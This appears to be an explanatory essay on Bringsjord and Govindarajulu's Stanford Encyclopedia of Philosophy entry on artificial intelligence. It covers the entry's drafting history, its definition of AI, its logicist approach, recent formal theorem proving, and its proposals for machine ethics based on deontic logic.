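# The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Entry on Artificial Intelligence by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu

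## How the entry was written and how it is used

*Artificial Intelligence*, by Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, surveys the field of AI for philosophers. It appeared in July 2018 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP), a free online reference work. Specialists write the encyclopedia's entries, other specialists referee them, and authors can revise their entries after publication.

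The entry introduces the history and methods of AI and the philosophical disputes around it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also take positions of their own. They hold that AI aims to build artificial animals and persons, that formal logic remains central to this work, that moral machines should follow a code written in logic, and that human-level AI is far off.

In their acknowledgments, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu thank anonymous referees for "meticulous reviews" from late 2015 to early 2016, and the SEP editor Uri Nodelman for technical and editorial help. They also thank Peter Norvig and the publisher Prentice-Hall for letting them use figures from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA), the textbook by Stuart Russell and Norvig, which their survey follows in its structure.

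### The authors and the plan of the entry

Both authors come from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a technical university in Troy, New York, and both build systems that reason in formal logic. The entry's bibliography includes much of this work. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues published a plan for governing robots by deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. He later wrote with Govindarajulu on checking a robot's ethical software by mathematical proof (2015) and on a computational model of the doctrine of double effect, a principle about harms that a person foresees but does not intend (2017). Research offices of the US Navy and Air Force supported the pair. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu are therefore describing their own school when they write that the logic-based approach is "alive and thriving", though a stake in the subject is normal in an encyclopedia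 written by specialists.

Much of the entry depends on the contrast between logicist AI and machine learning. In logicist AI, a programmer gives a system formulas, for example that all penguins are birds and that Tweety is a penguin. The system then derives by fixed rules that Tweety is a bird, and anyone can inspect the steps. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples instead of formulas, say 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each labeled with the right answer. A procedure then adjusts numbers inside the system until its outputs fit the answers. What the system has learned is stored in those numbers, and no one can easily read it from them. Today's chatbots are built with machine learning.

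The entry has nine sections. The first traces the history of AI from the 1950s back through Descartes to Aristotle, and the second covers competing definitions of AI. The third, on approaches to AI, describes logicist methods alongside neural networks, which are simple units connected by adjustable numerical weights. The fourth covers the growth of machine learning and probabilistic methods. "AI in the Wild" covers applications such as web search, self-driving cars and translation, and "Moral AI" covers machine ethics. The seventh section, "Philosophical AI", is about AI research that grows out of philosophical problems. The eighth is about the philosophy of AI, including John Searle's Chinese Room and other arguments against thinking machines. The last section is about the future.

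Four supplements carry technical detail that would have swollen the main text:

- AIXI, a theoretical design for a generally intelligent agent
- DeepQA, the architecture behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson
- Bayesian networks, which are diagrams for reasoning with probabilities
- OSCAR, a reasoning program by the philosopher John Pollock

Another link leads to a fuller treatment of neural networks. The entry has more than forty notes on a separate page, *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*, which include some of the authors' most candid remarks.

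### From the early draft to the published text

Bringsjord was working on the text about twelve years before it appeared. An early draft of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* is still on a Rensselaer server, labeled "pre-published version" and with a 2006 copyright line in his name alone. It is date-stamped August 15, 2006, but some of the text must be later, because Bringsjord describes as "recent" an address that the philosopher Jim Moor gave at the American Philosophical Association's eastern meeting in late December 2006. The draft is plainly unfinished, since one list of references has three asterisks in place of a title.

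A surprising amount of the early draft went into print. The opening definition of AI is the same word for word, as are most of the history and most of the discussion of Searle. Some of the old wording was out of date by 2018. In both versions, J. R. Lucas put forward his argument from Gödel's theorem "four decades ago". The entry gives 1964 as the date of Lucas's paper, so the phrase was about right in 2006 but more than a decade out in 2018. A subtler case concerns logic-based AI, the authors' own field. Bringsjord wrote in the early draft that its techniques had reached, "as of 2006, a level of impressive maturity". The entry keeps the judgement but drops the date, so an assessment from 2006 reads like one from 2018.

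The changes the authors did make mostly record the rise of neural networks. The clearest example is recognising handwritten digits. Both versions recommend this task for teaching and describe the same set of 60,000 labelled digits as a benchmark for comparing learning methods. In the draft, Bringsjord wrote that "kernel machines currently reign as the best approach". (Kernel machines classify a new example by measuring how similar it is to examples from the training set.) The published version has a similarly worded sentence in which neural networks "currently reign", based on a ranking from 2016.

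The passage on training went through a similar reversal. A network needs several layers to represent all but the simplest relations between input and output, and in the draft Bringsjord thought it "safe to say" that such networks "are very hard to train". The 2018 version puts the verb in the past tense and adds, "This changed in the mid 2000s". Bringsjord and Govindarajulu credit methods that made better use of hardware. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, consists of long runs of simple arithmetic, which newer chips do well. They add that engineers could first train the layers on unlabeled data, so that an early layer of a face-recognition network might detect edges and a later one eyes and noses. If the mid-2000s is the right date, the change was already under way while Bringsjord was writing that the difficulty was fundamental, a view that others shared.

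Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also made smaller updates. The draft called Common Logic, a shared language for translating between logical systems, "soon to be an ISO standard", and the entry describes it as a published standard. They later cut the draft's claim that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer speed, "shows no sign of failing". They moved OSCAR and the worked example of a Bayesian network from the main text into supplements. They added Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the 2016 win by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go, an account of deep learning, and a discussion of the Singularity, the supposed point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and then rapidly improves itself.

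Machine ethics is the largest new subject. The draft has no section on it. The closest it comes is in the opening paragraph, which lists logics for "deontic reasoning" among the tools that AI has taken from philosophy. The omission is a little odd, since Bringsjord's own plan for governing robots with deontic logic dates from the same year. By 2018 the entry had a section on machine ethics, centred on three of the authors' own papers.

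The 2006 and 2018 versions reach the same conclusion about general intelligence. Both say that the most articulate computers "still can't meaningfully debate a sharp toddler" (a remark chatbots have since made out of date) and that AI has not produced even an artefact that points towards general intelligence. The 2018 version revises the account of what neural networks could do and adds the victories of Watson and AlphaGo. It keeps the earlier conclusion on the grounds that each system excelled at one narrow thing, but the wording predates both victories.

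This layering makes parts of the entry hard to date. One paragraph of "AI in the Wild" describes web search as it stood "in 2014" and self-driving cars "as of mid 2018", but illustrates the cars with a magazine article from 2011. The referees also did not see everything in its final form, since the section on machine ethics includes the authors' 2017 paper on double effect, which came out after the only reviewing round that the acknowledgments mention. The date of the work cited for a claim is a better guide to the claim's age than 2018.

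### Revisions since 2018

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) keeps a public log of new and revised entries. The log for summer 2018 lists the entry as new on July 12, with no revision by mid-September. The log for late September to December 19 lists no revision either, though Richmond Thomason revised the related entry "Logic and Artificial Intelligence" on November 2. Later evidence also suggests that the entry has not been revised. In July 2026 its notes page still had a 2018 copyright line, and web sources in the bibliography have access dates of July 2018. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu still call the third edition of AIMA, from 2009, "the current one", although Russell and Norvig published a fourth in 2020.

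This evidence suggests that the text has had no substantive revision in eight years, so it predates nearly the whole history of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Such a gap matters more in a survey of AI than it would in an entry on Descartes. The encyclopedia has since covered part of the subject in a separate entry by Vincent C. Müller, "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", added on April 30, 2020.

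### Who uses it, and for what

The entry's first sentence, which defines AI as the field devoted to building artificial animals and, for many, artificial persons, is the part that others reuse. The GovLab's *Artificial Intelligence*, a post by a research centre on technology and governance, reproduces the entry's opening without commentary. The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence* carries the same extract. Wikipedia's article on the philosophy of artificial intelligence gives a similar definition near its start.

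Reposts of this kind show that people go to the SEP for a definition, but not that anyone has weighed the definition or the arguments that follow it. The extract keeps the marker for the first note but omits the note itself, in which the authors concede that some AI researchers "will surely not see themselves as striving to build animals and/or persons" but argue that the description still fits these researchers' work. Someone who reads only the repost will not learn that the definition is contestable, that its authors knew this, or that the sentence dates from 2006.

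Substantive discussion of the entry is harder to find and can be harsh. On the discussion site LessWrong, a thread titled *artificial intelligence new entry at stanford encyclopedia* drew some hostile comments. One reader complained that the entry more or less endorses Searle's Chinese Room, that its final section is scornful of predictions of superhuman AI, and that it relies strangely heavily on AIMA for a survey of a whole field. The reader's "uncharitable but tempting" explanation was that Bringsjord did not know the field well.

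The complaint about AIMA is partly justified. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu anticipate it by saying that any rival textbook would have served, and they point out that Nils Nilsson's has much the same structure. Their choice was therefore not eccentric, but any textbook lags behind the field, and this matters when the best method for reading digits changed between draft and publication. The bibliography makes it hard to believe that they were ignorant of the field.

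The same commenter also criticized Bringsjord for an older paper arguing that P equals NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe the opposite. According to the commenter, Bringsjord noted that a physical system seems to find the best answer in small cases of one such problem, and concluded that some physical system would find it in every case. If that account is fair, the inference is bad, but nothing in the entry depends on it. It does slightly resemble Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's argument in the entry against Daniel Dennett's view that AI is a branch of philosophy. There they appeal to the possibility that minds exceed what any standard computer can do, but they are more careful and say only that this might be so, for all anyone knows.

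Bringsjord's scepticism about AI is also known from outside the entry. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport 2022) is a draft of the "Yes" side of a proposed debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue "No". Bringsjord and Govindarajulu credit William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, with the most formidable reply to Searle from within AI. Rapaport defines AI differently from the entry, as the branch of computer science that investigates whether, and how far, cognition is computable. A well-established negative answer would then be a result of AI research, whereas under the entry's definition, which states a goal, it would look more like a failure.

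### Who paid for the Dartmouth workshop

The entry contains at least one clear factual error. In note 29, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu state that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which they treat as the official start of AI. But the US government did not found DARPA until 1958, under the name ARPA. The money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, to which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon had applied in 1955.

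The mistake dates from the early draft, in which Bringsjord called the workshop "DARPA-sponsored" in the first sentence of the history. That description is gone from the same sentence in the published version, perhaps because somebody caught the problem there, but the authors still make the claim twice in note 29. The second time, they add that the agency was responding to a proposal containing the phrase "a large part of human thought". The proposal did contain that phrase, but it went to Rockefeller. The authors also give another wrong date in note 29, placing Minsky and Seymour Papert's critique of neural networks in 1959, although they correctly give 1969 in the main text.

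The entry uses the funding claim to support a larger one, that AI "has always been very much at the mercy" of military money. The larger claim is quite plausible for the decades after 1960, but wrong about the founding event, which a private foundation paid for. None of the entry's philosophical arguments depends on this claim. But the error went uncorrected from 2006 through refereeing and publication, in a note that few people probably had reason to check, and there are other slips, such as "Lee Seedol" for the Go champion Lee Sedol. It is safer to confirm dates, names and sponsors from the entry in another source, especially those from its notes.

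## What the entry says AI is, and the place it gives to logic

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu first define AI as building artificial animals and artificial persons. In brackets, they add that creatures that only appear to be animals or persons "in suitable contexts" also count. They call these brackets indispensable. Without them, the definition would exclude anyone who wants useful behaviour and does not care whether there is a mind behind it.

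Bringsjord and Govindarajulu defend this in note 1 by saying that animals and humans are the only intelligent beings anyone has found, so whatever a researcher sets out to build, on any orthodox account of the field, will be an artificial counterpart of one or the other. They set aside researchers who hope to go far beyond anything in nature.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also report a classroom exercise from the AI researcher Jim Hendler. The teacher asks students what AI is, and many say it is the building of intelligent creatures. Asked for examples, they name creatures ranging from insects through rodents and apes to people. When asked how these differ, they more or less list the topics in an AI textbook's table of contents. But the second question asks for creatures, so it is no surprise that the students name animals.

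The defence also has a drawback. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu list spam filters among the successes of machine learning, and a spam filter is the counterpart of an animal only in the sense that a person could do the same sorting. The definition is hard to refute when read this generously, but the word "animal" then adds little to it.

Other reference works define AI without mentioning animals. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Hauser's *Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the possession of intelligence, or the exercise of thought, by machines. AI is then a property that machines may or may not have, so whether any exists is an open question. Müller's *Philosophy of AI* (2025) distinguishes a research programme to create intelligent agents from a set of computing methods that share the name. He unites the two by defining AI as the creation of intelligent behaviour through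 computing machines, where intelligence is the ability to pursue goals flexibly. Müller also ranks the abilities of animals, from a fly that keeps bumping into a window to a human who finds the key, but he doesn't use this ranking to define the field. His definition seems the most practical of the three, since it easily covers a spam filter and leaves open whether a chatbot thinks.

### Four goals and a formula

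For a more exact account, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu turn to AIMA, where Russell and Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether the machine should think or act, and by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality. The four possible goals are systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally, or act rationally. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine must pass for a human in written conversation, falls under acting like humans. Russell and Norvig want systems that act rationally.

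Russell put this last goal into a formula. He treats an intelligent agent as a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action, and defines the perfectly rational agent as

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E, U)

- f is an agent, that is, one particular way of turning perceptions into actions.
- E is the class of environments in which the agent has to operate.
- U is the performance measure, which gives a score to the sequence of states that the environment goes through while the agent acts.
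- V is the expected utility, roughly the agent's average score over a great many runs.
- argmax_f means "the f for which this value is highest", and f_opt is that agent.

Suppose one cleaning robot scores 4, 6 and 8 equally often and another always scores 5. The first is the better agent because it averages 6, even though it sometimes scores lower than the second.

Nobody can usually build f_opt. It is easy to describe a program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish the search. Russell therefore proposed a more modest target, bounded optimality. Fix a machine M, consider only the programs P that can run on it, and look for the one whose agent scores highest:

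P_opt,M = argmax_P V(Agent(P, M), E, U)

This formula accounts for hardware limits but leaves E and U unspecified. Both are easy to specify for chess. For a generally intelligent agent, however, E would have to be a model of the whole physical and social world, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call "hopelessly difficult", at least for now. The formula defines what it would mean to be best at a task only once somebody has specified the task.

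The formula also fits awkwardly with the opening definition, since a perfectly rational agent need not resemble any animal. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply in note 20 that they refer to animals and persons as a convenient shortcut, because those creatures have the powers that put an agent high on AIMA's scale. They concede one important difference, which is that persons are conscious and Russell and Norvig's account of rationality does not require consciousness.

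The LessWrong reader quoted earlier complained that the entry draws so heavily on AIMA. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply in note B2 that the core topics "don't vary" between textbooks, and they promise to update the entry if a more encyclopedic textbook appears. But textbooks can agree with one another and still miss what matters next, and the entry itself contains a good example of such an omission. Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott's 1985 textbook was comprehensive for its time, yet its index doesn't include the word "neural", and the book that revived neural networks came out a year later.

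### How a logicist agent works

Russell's formula is silent on what happens between perceiving and acting. Logicist AI fills the gap with formulas and inference, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe the life of a logicist agent roughly like this:

1. A human designer studies the world and writes down a starting set of formulas, Δ₀, called the knowledge base. The designer has a formal model of the world and makes sure that every formula in Δ₀ is true in it.
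2. The agent adjusts its knowledge base by some method of reasoning, which turns Δ₀ into Δ₁.
3. It acts in pursuit of its goals, and this may change the world.
4. It senses the world again and receives new formulas, Γ₁. It pools them with Δ₁ and adjusts the result to get Δ₂. Then it acts again, and so on.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu regret that many people take "adjusting" to mean only adding whatever follows by deduction, when it can also mean dropping a belief. In one of their examples, you are at work and believe that your house is still standing, until you read on your screen that a tornado has flattened the neighbourhood.

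An agent in your place might start with a Δ₀ that contains two formulas, "The house was standing this morning" and "A house that was standing this morning is standing now, unless something has destroyed it". The agent knows of nothing that has destroyed the house, so it assumes that nothing has and adds "The house is standing", which gives Δ₁. It then orders a parcel to the address. Next it senses Γ₁, "A tornado has destroyed every house on the street, this one included". The "unless" now applies, so the agent drops "The house is standing" when it forms Δ₂, and cancels the parcel. Both formulas from Δ₀ are still there and still true.

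Classical deduction cannot do this because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when you add more. In symbols, if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ for every ψ, where ⊢ means "proves" and ∪ combines the two sets. If an agent deduced "The house is standing" from rules without exceptions and then learned that the house was not standing, it would keep the old conclusion and end up with a contradiction. Logicists therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new premises can overturn old conclusions. One of them, circumscription, has the agent assume that there are as few exceptions as its information allows.

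Planning has the same problem. In one early method, the agent looks for a proof that some sequence of actions leads to its goal, and the actions named in the proof become its plan. In note 34 Bringsjord applies this to fetching his mail. One day he found his route cordoned off because a crew was cutting down an elm there without his permission. He and Govindarajulu conclude that deducing plans in advance with "straight" logic will work "at best in only a few cases". They add that the failure counts against one method in one logic, not against logicism as a whole. That is fair, but even with more flexible logics, somebody still has to supply the rules about what can go wrong, and there is no obvious limit to how many are needed, even for a walk to the mailbox.

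Speed is a separate problem. No program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. "Encoding down" avoids this problem when the number of objects is finite. If the world contains only a, b and c, then "Everything is F" means "a is F, and b is F, and c is F", and "Something is F" means the same list with "or". This removes the quantifiers "all" and "some" and leaves propositional logic, in which a program can always decide whether a formula follows. With three simple statements, it needs to check only eight combinations of true and false.

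The drawback is that the number of statements grows quickly. A rule about every pair of objects becomes 9 statements in this small world, and a rule about every triple becomes 27. With a thousand objects, the rule about triples becomes a billion statements. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that the check can be very quick "in certain clusters of cases", which is accurate, but this doesn't solve the problem in general.

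### Could logic capture all of cognition?

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu themselves raise the objection that logic, though a natural tool for a mathematics problem, seems an odd one for catching a ball. Their examples are a hawk diving at its prey and a baseball outfielder chasing a fly ball, and neither seems to be proving theorems. They offer two arguments that logic might still cover such cases, and they call both "brutally reductionistic".

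One argument is that a complete proof system for first-order logic can simulate anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. If the outfielder's brain computes the path of the ball, some series of proofs could reproduce that computation. The other argument is that mathematics can be expressed in logic, so any rival approach to AI that has a mathematical description also has a logical one. As evidence, the Mizar project alone had verified about 50,000 theorems by computer.

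Both premises are sound, but they give the logicist little support. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say later in the same part that neural networks "could be used for arbitrary computation". So the first argument gives no reason to prefer logic to its rivals, because it would equally support a neural theory of everything or any other scheme with the full power of a computer.

Even if logic can simulate a process, it isn't necessarily a good way to build it. Hauser points out that computers are all equivalent in theory, apart from their speed, but that speed is crucial in practice. An outfielder, for example, has only a few seconds to act. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu make a similar point in note 42, against people who predict human-level AI from the growth of computing power. They write that Turing machines have unlimited storage and can run as fast as you like, yet programming them can be "fiendishly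 difficult", and the hard part is finding the right representations and algorithms. This is a good reply to the forecasters, and it works equally well against the argument from simulation, which depends on already having those representations and algorithms.

The second argument confuses describing a thing in logic with making it out of logic. A meteorologist can write the equations of a storm in a formal system, but the storm does not perform deductions. Similarly, one can specify every weight of a trained network in set theory without finding a formula in the network that defines a cat.

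The entry's practical evidence is more interesting. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling showed in 1986 how a designer can use logic to specify a simple machine that then reacts quickly without doing any logic itself. Around 2000, Eyal Amir and Pedrito Maynard-Reid went further and had a robot control itself in an office by proving theorems as it went. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admit that an office is very different from a ballpark, and say it is an open question whether faster provers will close the gap. But for teaching neural networks, they recommend a problem that "seems unnatural to tackle using logicist techniques", and choose reading handwritten digits. That is a sensible choice, and by making it they concede that logic is the wrong place to start for some tasks.

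### Statistics, arguments and mixtures

Supporters of logic and of its rivals clashed at Dartmouth in July 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop. Charniak's 1985 textbook had expressed almost everything in first-order logic, from bowling balls in the chapter on vision to the meaning of "the red block". By 1993 he had switched to statistics. At the conference he announced that logicist AI was moribund and that the statistical approach was the only promising one for the next fifty years. John McCarthy, who had helped to found logicist AI, defended it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that most of the conference's energy came from this clash.

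Twenty of the fifty years have passed. Charniak was right about language, his own subject. The systems that now converse and translate learned from enormous amounts of text, not from formulas for "the red block". But he went too far about logic as a whole, as the recent history of mathematics shows.

One can reason about uncertainty by weighing arguments instead of assigning probabilities, as a detective might when considering the evidence for and against a suspect's guilt. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu like this idea, but write that argument-based approaches to uncertain and defeasible reasoning are "virtually non-existent in AI", with John Pollock's work as an exception.

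By 2018 that had been wrong for a long time. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a paper that gave the subject a simple mathematical basis. He recorded only which arguments attack which, and ignored what they are made of. A set of arguments is defensible if no members attack each other and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. In the tornado case, "A tornado flattened the street" attacks "It stood this morning, so it stands now". If you then learn that the tornado report was about another town with the same name, this third argument defeats the tornado argument, and the original argument is defensible again.

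Dung showed that several existing nonmonotonic logics were special cases of his scheme, and a research field grew from it. The field has had its own conference series, Computational Models of Argument, since 2006, a journal since 2010 and a software competition since 2015. It is small compared with machine learning, but calling it "virtually non-existent" is unfair and may mislead philosophers, who are among the readers most likely to want this work.

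Bringsjord and Govindarajulu did better in forecasting that engineers would build applications from a mixture of logic, probability and neural networks. They thought this a "virtual certainty", but treated a deeper theoretical union as only a possibility. Their example, AlphaGo, is a weak one for logic because it combines statistical search with two neural networks and uses no formal proof, though mathematics has since provided a better example.

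### Theorem provers and proof checkers in 2026

In note 4, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call it remarkable that automated theorem provers fail on many problems that the best undergraduates in logic courses solve routinely, for instance in elementary set theory. They had in mind programs such as Vampire, which search for proofs by applying fixed rules of inference. These programs had some successes, and the entry mentions the best known, the 1996 proof that all Robbins algebras are Boolean, though it credits the prover Otter instead of a related program, EQP. In note 11 the authors go further and write that humans routinely succeed on problems that are unsolvable for a Turing machine, and that on these "no AI system excels". This is confused, because only an infinite family of problems can be unsolvable in Turing's sense, and a program could also solve whichever members of the family a student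 solves.

Machines have now gone far past the undergraduates, though through trained neural models rather than the route logicists expected. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for more than 160 years. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of formal code, and according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checking programs accepted it. In December OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that a checker accepted the central theorem.

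The checker in both cases was Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that dates from 2013. A person or a model writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, and a small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows by the rules. This is fully formal logic, although Lean uses a richer system than first-order logic. Until recently, translating mathematics into Lean took so much work that most mathematicians stayed away. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, roughly estimates that formalising one 166-page OpenAI paper would once have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) now gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

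Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement says what the mathematician meant. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This statement is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

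This matters for the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the code is only a corollary from that paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a result that comes with Lean code has not necessarily been checked by Lean.

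Anthropic's paper of December 2, 2026 on the invariant subspace problem shows what a fuller check involves. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space (a kind of infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles) must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which passed three separate checking programs. The auditors also checked the definitions to confirm that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces, so a proof about those would not have been new.

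This gives the logicists considerable support. Mathematics can be cast in logic on a much larger scale than Mizar's 50,000 theorems, and formal proof has become the standard for judging the work of systems that people cannot otherwise inspect. The mixture that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu predicted also exists, in systems where a neural network finds the proof and a logical system checks it.

It gives much less support to the logicist picture of an agent. No designer gave these models a knowledge base of true formulas, and a trained network searches for the proof. Mathematics is also the most favourable case, because its statements have exact formal versions. "The house is standing" has no agreed formal version. If experts have to audit the formal statement of a theorem about operators, a robot's formal description of a street will be no easier to get right.

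Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that formalisms other than logical systems "fail to include knowledge in the normal sense", because they contain no declarative statements for the system to know. This test is stricter than that of a logicist who replies that any model which produces valid proofs must be reasoning logically, whatever it is made of, though in one sense that reply is true. By the entry's test, the model that settled the invariant subspace problem knew nothing about operators. If so, a machine can prove theorems without knowledge in the logicist's sense.

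## Machine ethics as a moral code written in logic

In the "Moral AI" section of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu distinguish machine ethics, which is about what a machine ought to do, from computer ethics, which is about how people should act when computers are involved. Computer ethics covers whether a company may sell software with a known fault, for example, while machine ethics covers whether a hospital robot may withhold a painkiller when no human is there to decide.

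Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think the most general way to build such a robot is to give it a moral code and engineer it to follow that code in all circumstances. People could write the code in directly, or the machine could read it somewhere or infer it from more basic laws. They add that the field is not currently concerned with where the code comes from. This is a sensible division of labour for logicians, but it sets aside much of what people disagree about in ethics, and a method that makes a robot obey any code would also make it obey a bad one.

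### Obligation as a logical operator

Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O(p) means "it ought to be that p". A proposition p is forbidden if O(¬p), where ¬ means "not", and permitted otherwise. Standard deontic logic, the simplest system, includes two principles that seem harmless. The first is that if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q). The second is that if O(p), then not O(¬p).

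Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, show how this system breaks down, using a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

1. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation: O(s).
2. It ought to be that, if Jones operates, he tells the patient so beforehand: O(s → t).
3. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬s → O(¬t).
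4. Jones does not operate: ¬s.

All four statements can be true together. But the first two imply O(t), the last two imply O(¬t), and the logic rules out having both. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove any action permissible as soon as one surgeon failed in his duty.

Richer logics avoid the problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, tie each obligation to a situation and add operators for knowledge, belief and intention, because ordinary first-order logic handles these notions badly. Suppose an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary relation, one can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the agent knows Moe is the killer.

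This expressiveness makes finding proofs slower and less certain. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues expected the problem to be manageable because a robot's code and background facts would total no more than about four million formulas and provers were getting faster. But no program, however fast, can decide whether every formula in first-order logic is provable, and this limit also applies to the richer systems.

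### The 2006 blueprint

Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a robot take a significant action only if it can prove the action permissible under a code chosen by human overseers. The code may be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a mixture. Logicians translate it into formulas and add general truths about time and action, along with local facts such as a hospital's floor plan. If the robot's prover cannot settle whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and the overseers take over, with an interactive prover to help them.

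Bringsjord and colleagues use the example of an intensive care unit in 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. A second robot looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues write down four candidate codes and test whether the best outcome provably follows from each. It follows from only one, which requires the first robot to keep the life support on and the second to give the drug on time.

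The proof shows how the machinery works but is not much of a test. The best outcome is by definition the one in which both robots do these two things, and the proof assumes that the robots meet their most stringent obligations. The conclusion therefore nearly restates the premises. Another of the four codes requires both robots to do the opposite, and the same machinery would enforce that code equally well.

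### What a proof covers

The case for proof over testing is still good. A robot that behaves well in ten thousand trials may fail in the next. A proof can cover every case at once. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, and their sum is 2(m + n), so it is always even. Similarly, a proof that a robot's software never releases a drug without a recorded prescription would cover infinitely many combinations of patient, dose and time.

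*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2015) describes a fault that such checking can catch. A robot cares for a poor patient. One software module obliges it to meet the patient's needs, and another reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. According to the robot's knowledge base, it must have money to give money, and the only other way to get it is to sell drugs, which is illegal. The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes inspection alone, but a theorem prover checking them together finds the contradiction. The system can then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that restores consistency.

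The check works on descriptions of the modules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow a module to run on a neural network or even choose at random, provided that it comes with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and an account of what it knows and can do. Nobody knows how to write such an account reliably for a large neural network, and if the account is wrong, the proof does not apply to the actual robot.

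Perception raises the same difficulty. If a camera mistakes a child for a bag, the false formula "No person is in the way" enters the knowledge base, and the proof that the robot may drive on is still valid. Elsewhere in the entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call it a major unsolved issue that networks misclassify some inputs that look normal to people. They do not mention this in "Moral AI", where it would most damage their argument. It would also matter for the group's later proposal in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), since an AI must recognise a gunman before it can stop one. A robot with a verified ethical layer would still need a great deal of ordinary testing.

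### Double effect on a trolley track

The 2017 paper is the most developed example that the entry cites. The doctrine of double effect says when a person may do something that has both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise it as follows, for an agent considering an action:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its total benefit minus its total harm, up to some time horizon, exceeds a fixed threshold.
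3. The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

Their informal version includes a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. They leave it out of the program because it is hard to compute what an agent would prefer if things were different.

For the fourth condition they need a test of what counts as a means. They remove from the agent's information every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer happens, the bad effect was a means to it.

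The paper's version of the trolley problem has two lives against one, instead of the usual five against one. A runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move. In one case, the agent can throw a switch and send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, there is no switch, but the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him.

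Each death counts as −1 and the threshold is 0.5. If we count each death once, both actions pass the second condition, because one person dies instead of two, a gain of 1. With only one person to save, the gain would be 0 and both actions would fail this condition, while with five the gain would be 4 and both verdicts would stay the same. Neither action is forbidden, and in both cases the agent intends only to save the two people.

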